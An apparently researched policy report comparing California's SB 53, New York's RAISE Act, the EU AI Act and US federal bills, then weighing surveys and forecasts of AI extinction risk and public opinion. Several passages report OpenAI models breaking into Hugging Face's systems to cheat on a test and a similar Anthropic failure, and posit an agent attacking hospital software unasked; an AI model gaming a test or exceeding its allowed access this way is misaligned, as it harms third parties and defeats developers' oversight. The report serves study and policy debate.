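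SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three involve injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so unless they also deceived OpenAI, the company probably had no duty to report the attack. This is an odd gap in a law meant to produce evidence, since the attack is some of the best evidence available about how such models behave. Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

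New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but gives companies much less time to report incidents. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

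### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of risk. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. A system falls into this category because of how an organisation uses it, not how powerful it is. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, much as Amnesty International recommended after the Dutch affair.

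Other rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk from the most capable models that can spread at scale and could significantly affect the European market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition includes fundamental rights and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, it could cover the gradual build-up that Kasirzadeh describes. It is also much vaguer, since a company can establish whether 50 people died more easily than whether its model has harmed society as a whole.

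| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Size of the risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Significant effects, with no number |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" for models with systemic risk |
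| Maximum penalty for developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Ordinary harms | Not covered | Not covered | Covered through the list of high-risk uses |

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for most high-risk uses, which address ordinary harms, were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Its main explanation was that technical standards were not ready, which suggests that the proposed delay was due more to a lack of preparation than to a preference for working on catastrophic risks.

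### Two cases under two laws

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how SB 53 and the EU Act would treat an ordinary harm and a catastrophe. In the first case, an employer with offices in Los Angeles and Paris uses hiring software that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A firm with 40 employees made the software using another company's frontier model. In the second case, a frontier model working as a customer's agent attacks a supplier of hospital software, although nobody asked it to. Forty hospitals in California and France lose their computer systems, and 60 patients die. The table assumes that the EU's high-risk duties are in force.

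| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | No duties for the employer or the software firm. The developer of the frontier model has no duty to test for bias. | The software firm must examine its data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The employer must put a person in charge of oversight, tell applicants about the system and explain its role in a decision on request. |
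| Attack on hospitals | Before release, the developer must publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments. Afterwards, it must report the attack to the state. | Before release, the developer must test the model against misuse, reduce systemic risks and secure the model. Afterwards, it must report the attack and possible corrective measures. |

Applicants in Los Angeles would have to rely on employment law, which already forbids the discrimination but is hard to use if they don't know how the software assessed them. In Paris, the software firm might also have to report the bias to a regulator, because the EU treats a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, as it does a death. Supporters of regulating both kinds of risk have shared rules like this in mind.

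The two laws differ much less in the hospital case. Neither would compensate the families, who would have to sue under ordinary liability law, and California could fine the developer only for breaking its duties to publish, report and follow its own framework. The result would change if the developer had never sold the model and was using it only for its own research, because SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, while the EU Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the market.

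### Federal bills and the White House Accord

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

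The FRONTIER Act began in July as the part of the Great American AI Act that dealt with frontier oversight, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The original draft also required companies to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, so the narrower bill dropped at least one provision on ordinary harms. The bill's sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

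Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act, said he wants these organisations to compete because no fixed set of rules can keep up with the technology. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also reward lenient checkers if companies can choose who checks them.

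The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could help a small business owner whose computers were damaged by somebody else's AI agent, as well as the victims of a catastrophe.

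Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. The bill has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). SB 53 uses a similar threshold only to determine what companies must plan for and disclose. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would need to show that a model met the threshold before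 they could stop its release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

Meanwhile the administration is relying on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January.

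## How likely catastrophe is and how well anyone can know

Lawmakers in California and New York wrote rules about AI catastrophe without saying how likely one is. But they can't judge how much benefit such rules bring without a probability, because the expected loss from a disaster depends on its likelihood as well as its size. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that likelihood, so nearly all the available probabilities are opinions. Surveys have collected these from thousands of people, and the answers differ enormously.

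### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as a 15% response rate.

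One survey question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It set no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

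Many researchers took both extremes seriously. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the 2024 edition of its survey. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. The median must therefore have been at least 10%, up from 5% on most of the 2023 questions. This comparison may overstate the change, since 51% had already given 10% or more on one of the 2023 questions. The answers were also about two years old when they were published, so they don't reflect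 researchers' reactions to the models of 2026.

More than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers could hold this policy preference because they worry about unemployment or cybercrime, while thinking extinction very unlikely.

### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

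Another large survey seems to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive. They did this in June and July 2024, so their results are about as old as those of Grace's latest survey. People started 7,595 questionnaires, a response rate of 7.6%, and the final analysis covered 4,260 of them.

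Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3%, about 110 people, named existential risk. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

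Both results can be true because Grace and colleagues asked for a probability, while O'Donovan and colleagues in effect asked for a ranking. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction, and is certain that people are already using it to spread fake news. This person would be among those who gave at least 10% in Grace's survey, but might well write "fake news" when asked for a single worry in O'Donovan's. If a hundred researchers answered this way, the median in the first survey would be 10%, and none would name extinction in the second.

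The low ranking may mean that many researchers don't firmly believe the probabilities they give. A critic could argue that anyone who really believed in a 10% chance of everyone dying would name that as their biggest worry. But people's worries don't follow expected losses very closely. Most people are certain they will die one day, yet would name the rent or a sick child if asked what worried them most.

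The 3% also leaves out some people who fear catastrophe. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to make a virus would probably count under malicious use. Alignment and control was named by 4%. Because the researchers could put one answer in up to three categories, the share who named extinction, control or both is between 4% and 7%. Some respondents dismissed the idea, though. One whose answer counted as malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

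O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, and they offer the 3% figure as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative risks. The finding is good evidence that most AI researchers don't think first of extinction, but it can't show that they consider the chance negligible, because they weren't asked how likely it is.

### Safety leaders and other selected groups

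People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set ranged from 5% to 95%.

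The question did not mention AI, so these figures can also include nuclear war or a pandemic unrelated to AI. The respondents also disagreed about the outcome. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. People who think the danger is tiny seldom spend their careers trying to prevent it, so a high median among these leaders partly reflects who chose the work.

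An audience at Harvard University shows how strong such selection can be. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their mean answer was 50.5%. That is higher than the safety leaders' mean, although the audience presumably knew less about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

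| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Over half gave at least 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

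The individual estimates that newspapers reported after Jacob Coxon's resignation are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026).

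These numbers have different deadlines and conditions. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would be about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% in three years would be about 33% a year. But someone who accepted Williams's figure and thought there was an 80% chance of regulation that removed the danger would put the overall risk at 14%. Deadlines also change when people repeat the numbers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an article critical of these estimates, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Some experts avoid numbers altogether. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

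Estimates also rise when the disaster in question is smaller. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. These risks are surely not independent, since a single attack could count as both a weapons disaster and a failure of a dangerous AI capability. If they were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

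In that study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. At $10 million a life, a million deaths equals $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A bad year for cybercrime might conceivably pass the financial threshold without anyone dying. The result supports preparing for large economic losses from AI, but it provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

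### Who answered, and how the question was put

The most common objection to Grace's surveys is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many researchers unconcerned about AI may never have opened the questionnaire, and would have answered it differently.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. The surveyors paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence comes from people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median answer was also 5%, and people who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about AI.

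This shows that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median, but it can't show what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't reply think. Even if all of them put the risk at zero, the mean among everyone invited would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4%, still well above the 1% that Jones used as a baseline. But the median would fall to zero, so anyone who says that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% has to assume that the people who didn't reply are broadly like those who did.

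Each team has also criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's group focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace says O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for the 2023 survey. That comparison is unfair, because the 4% counts only the questionnaires in O'Donovan's final analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who answered even one question. Counting every questionnaire that people started raises O'Donovan's rate to 7.6%, about half of Grace's.

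Wording is a more serious problem than response rates. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, while others estimated the chance that it would do so because people couldn't control it. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. The surveyors assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording, perhaps because a specific story about losing control is easier to imagine.

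In another experiment, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Grace answers that only one study has found this effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable. Also, someone who meant one in a million but wanted to give a whole-number percentage would have written 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%.

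That is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers see a real danger. But if a change of wording can double the median, a government can't treat the difference between 5% and 10% as evidence about the size of the risk. Grace accepts this, and calls the forecasts rough estimates that should lead to more careful analysis instead of action on the exact numbers. Grace also thinks many respondents may have been thinking more of disempowerment than of literal extinction, so reporting their answers simply as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

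### The record of forecasters

Someone can know how to build AI without knowing how to predict its effects. One way to test people's predictions is to check their earlier ones against what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included experts on AI or other dangers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events in fields such as politics and economics. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

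This eightfold gap matters for policy. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.05% per decade, and the experts' figure to about 0.4%. Jones calculated that the best level of safety spending was zero if the risk over ten years was 0.1%, and 8.3% of GDP if it was 0.5%. So a government might spend nothing if it trusted the superforecasters, but several per cent of GDP if it trusted the experts.

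In 2025 the institute scored the predictions whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%.

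The experts could be right about fast progress and still be wrong about extinction, because a catastrophe would require more than that. A person can foresee rapid progress without knowing whether people will keep control of the results. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. The tournament therefore gives a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will advance slowly, but it doesn't settle which group to believe about the danger.

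Other forecasts have erred in the same direction. AI Impacts reported that between the 2022 and 2023 editions of Grace's survey, fourteen months apart, researchers' estimates of when AI would reach human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Estimates that change by a decade or more in little over a year can't be very precise.

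The institute now also runs a regular panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics questions with a million-dollar prize each, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI helped prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline. This doesn't prove that a forecast of 30% was wrong, since things with a 30% chance happen often, but it fits the pattern of experts underestimating how soon AI would reach a particular goal.

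Panel forecasts can also mislead when people misread the question. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then corrected *Introducing LEAP* and the full report after critics objected. The panel had predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to actual progress, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

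### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on any of these figures. A probability can rest on past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or on a theory, as when an engineer calculates how much weight will break a bridge. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and nobody has a theory of it that could yield a number. The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a figure on a guess makes it look more rigorous than it is. Shendruk likewise complains that Hubinger's 10% sounded scientific.

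Their second point is that forecasters can't prove their skill on such questions. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over a century at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%, with the risk spread evenly over the period. The first then gives humanity a 99.5% chance of surviving the first ten years, and the second gives it 99.99%. If humanity does survive those ten years, an observer learns almost nothing about who was right. A good record on elections doesn't help much either, because a forecaster who is well calibrated on events with a 20% chance can still be very badly calibrated on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

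This argument is strongest against modest probabilities over long periods. A forecast like Williams's is easier to test. Williams gave people only a 30% chance of surviving three years with no regulation and no slowdown. If three such years pass and people survive, that would count clearly against someone who had put the risk at 70%, but hardly at all against someone who had put it at 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that an expert's private hunch is a poor reason. This argument is persuasive when the restriction is severe. A ban on training larger models, for example, needs a better public justification than one researcher's estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe.

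The usual reply is that a government can't avoid guessing. Grace writes that "policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future", including the decision to leave a technology alone. For example, the rule costing $500 million a year would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of a million deaths were above one in 4,000. A government that accepts the other assumptions but rejects the rule only because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Because the government hasn't stated this probability, nobody can challenge it.

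The reply is correct, but rejecting the rule implies only an upper limit on the probability, and even that depends on those other assumptions and on the government having decided by comparing costs. A legislature might instead reject the rule because it threatens free speech or because lawmakers doubt that testing works, and neither reason implies a particular view of the risk.

Governments can still act if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If the true probability could be anything from one in 100,000 to one in ten, a government can look for measures that are justified across most of that range. Cheap precautions such as protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents could easily qualify, as could measures that also help against ordinary cybercrime. A two-year slowdown could not, because it makes sense near the top of the range but very little near the bottom. People who want a slowdown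 need better evidence than surveys can provide, and many of them think the behavior of AI systems in 2026 provides it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers to cheat on a test.

People who fear loss of control see a small example of what they predicted, and they expect the consequences to grow as models become more capable. The models showed no sign of seeking freedom, but on this view that doesn't matter, because a system can do enormous damage while carrying out an ordinary task.

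Critics such as Mitchell and Newport attribute the attack to careless engineering in a test where the models were told to hack and the usual safeguards were switched off. On this view, the attack is no more evidence of approaching extinction than a chemical leak would be.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. They differ over how surprising the attack should have been to someone who thought AI was easy to control. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will be very hard to control, and that if it is, such an attack was 90% likely by now. If ordinary carelessness made the attack 60% likely even if AI is easy to control, the attack raises the 5% only to about 7%. If carelessness made it only 10% likely, the 5% rises to about 32%. Few people wrote down such estimates before the summer, so both sides can now say that they expected the attack.

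The critics are right that the test's conditions make it weaker evidence about models in normal use. But carelessness explains only why nothing stopped the models, not why they chose a target nobody had given them. A single team's bad luck is also a less convincing explanation because Anthropic had a similar failure at about the same time.

The chance of a catastrophe depends on how carefully people run AI systems as well as on what the systems tend to do. Two of the companies with the most safety researchers made serious mistakes within weeks of each other, so even an observer who blames the engineers entirely should think catastrophe somewhat more likely than before, unless the companies have since become much more careful.

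However, nobody can use the attack to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Aviation regulators have records of both near misses and crashes, so they can estimate how often near misses lead to crashes. AI has had a few disclosed incidents and no catastrophes. Outsiders also don't know how many failures companies kept to themselves or how many tests ended without trouble. The number of tests matters because two break-ins in a hundred tests would be alarming, while two in ten million would be a sign that containment usually works.

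## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out ordinary harms

Critics have long said that warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out attention to ordinary harms, and this could be true even if a catastrophe is likely enough to justify some rules. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A UK House of Lords committee accepted that it could not rule out catastrophe, but warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

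The editors were worried about public debate and the committee about government, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. Voters might worry about their jobs as much as ever while legislators, who have limited time for hearings, stopped working on the subject. The claim therefore needs separate tests for what individuals worry about, what journalists cover, and what institutions fund and enact.

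### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence about individuals is experimental. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

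One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, people who had just read about it should have given immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no result from that study.

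| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly affected what people thought about existential risk. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one participant in four moving up a point. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly or stayed about the same. If anything, reading that AI might destroy humanity seems to make some people more willing to believe that it can cause lesser harms too.

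The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result just missed the threshold, at 5.1%, which is too close to dismiss. However, Study 3 asked more people the same question and found a small rise that could easily be chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any crowding out of this kind is probably slight.

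Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. Rating the impact of human extinction no higher than that of biased software is strange, and the scale may partly explain it, since someone who gives job losses a nine can rate extinction only one point higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

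The experiments don't test the years of repetition that concern critics, because participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give everything a high score. They didn't have to choose between risks, as someone with one free evening a week must choose between a meeting about hiring software and one about superintelligence.

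Longer exposure can change opinions more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after the event, held at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. But the reported changes all concern existential risk, so they don't show whether anyone became less concerned about fraud or unemployment.

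In December 2025, 77% of American voters were concerned that AI would take jobs, 9 points more than in June 2023, according to Napolitan News Service (2025). The earlier poll came just after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, so concern about job losses grew during two and a half years of prominent warnings about catastrophe. It might have grown faster without those warnings, but a critic who expected them to crowd out ordinary harms would not have predicted the increase in 2023.

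### What moves people to act

People can worry about something without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

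Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of the public, although they came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues believe AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand protection against it, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

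The results don't divide neatly between ordinary and catastrophic themes. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than inequality and mental health, which are ordinary harms. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower the average, as happened with mental health. The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade some people.

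If messages about extinction rarely move people to act, they probably draw few activists away from other causes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. Ordinary harms would then bring attention to catastrophic risk instead of losing attention to it. The plan could fail if legislators passed only what voters asked for, since a law that keeps chatbots from befriending children would not stop someone from making a virus.

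Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They explain this partly by people's tendency to engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They think films about nuclear war could move the public in the 1980s because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of other cities. On this reasoning, warnings about loss of control might work better after a real incident.

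### Whether September 2026 changed public opinion

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face together were such an incident. The columnist Matthew Yglesias writes in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) that he didn't think much of the resignation at first, but that it became a huge national story after the attack. Any change in opinion could be due to either event or both.

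Before September, many Americans took the danger of AI seriously, but few treated it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Of those surveyed, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These figures come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that expecting extinction hardly affects whether a voter gives AI priority.

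In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the past year. By March it was 30th of 40 and still rising fastest, according to the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that another Blue Rose report on AI was an exercise in finding slogans for the Democratic Party. That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's questions about particular arguments, but it matters less for a ranking of 40 issues, especially one that put AI near the bottom.

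An Associated Press poll with the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll released on 29 September, found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but "guardrails" could refer to rules against deepfakes or to rules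 meant to prevent extinction.

When public alarm about loss of control was at its height, Americans were about as keen for the government to protect workers as to guard against that risk. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because respondents could again rate every issue as important.

AI ranks much lower when polls make people choose among issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in October, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and 3% of those in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem. Even so, AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the Times poll of battleground states. Comparing June's 6% with October's 3% can't show whether September raised AI's importance to voters, because one question let them pick two issues and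 the other asked for a single problem. But AI was still far behind the economy, which 22% of voters named in the Times poll.

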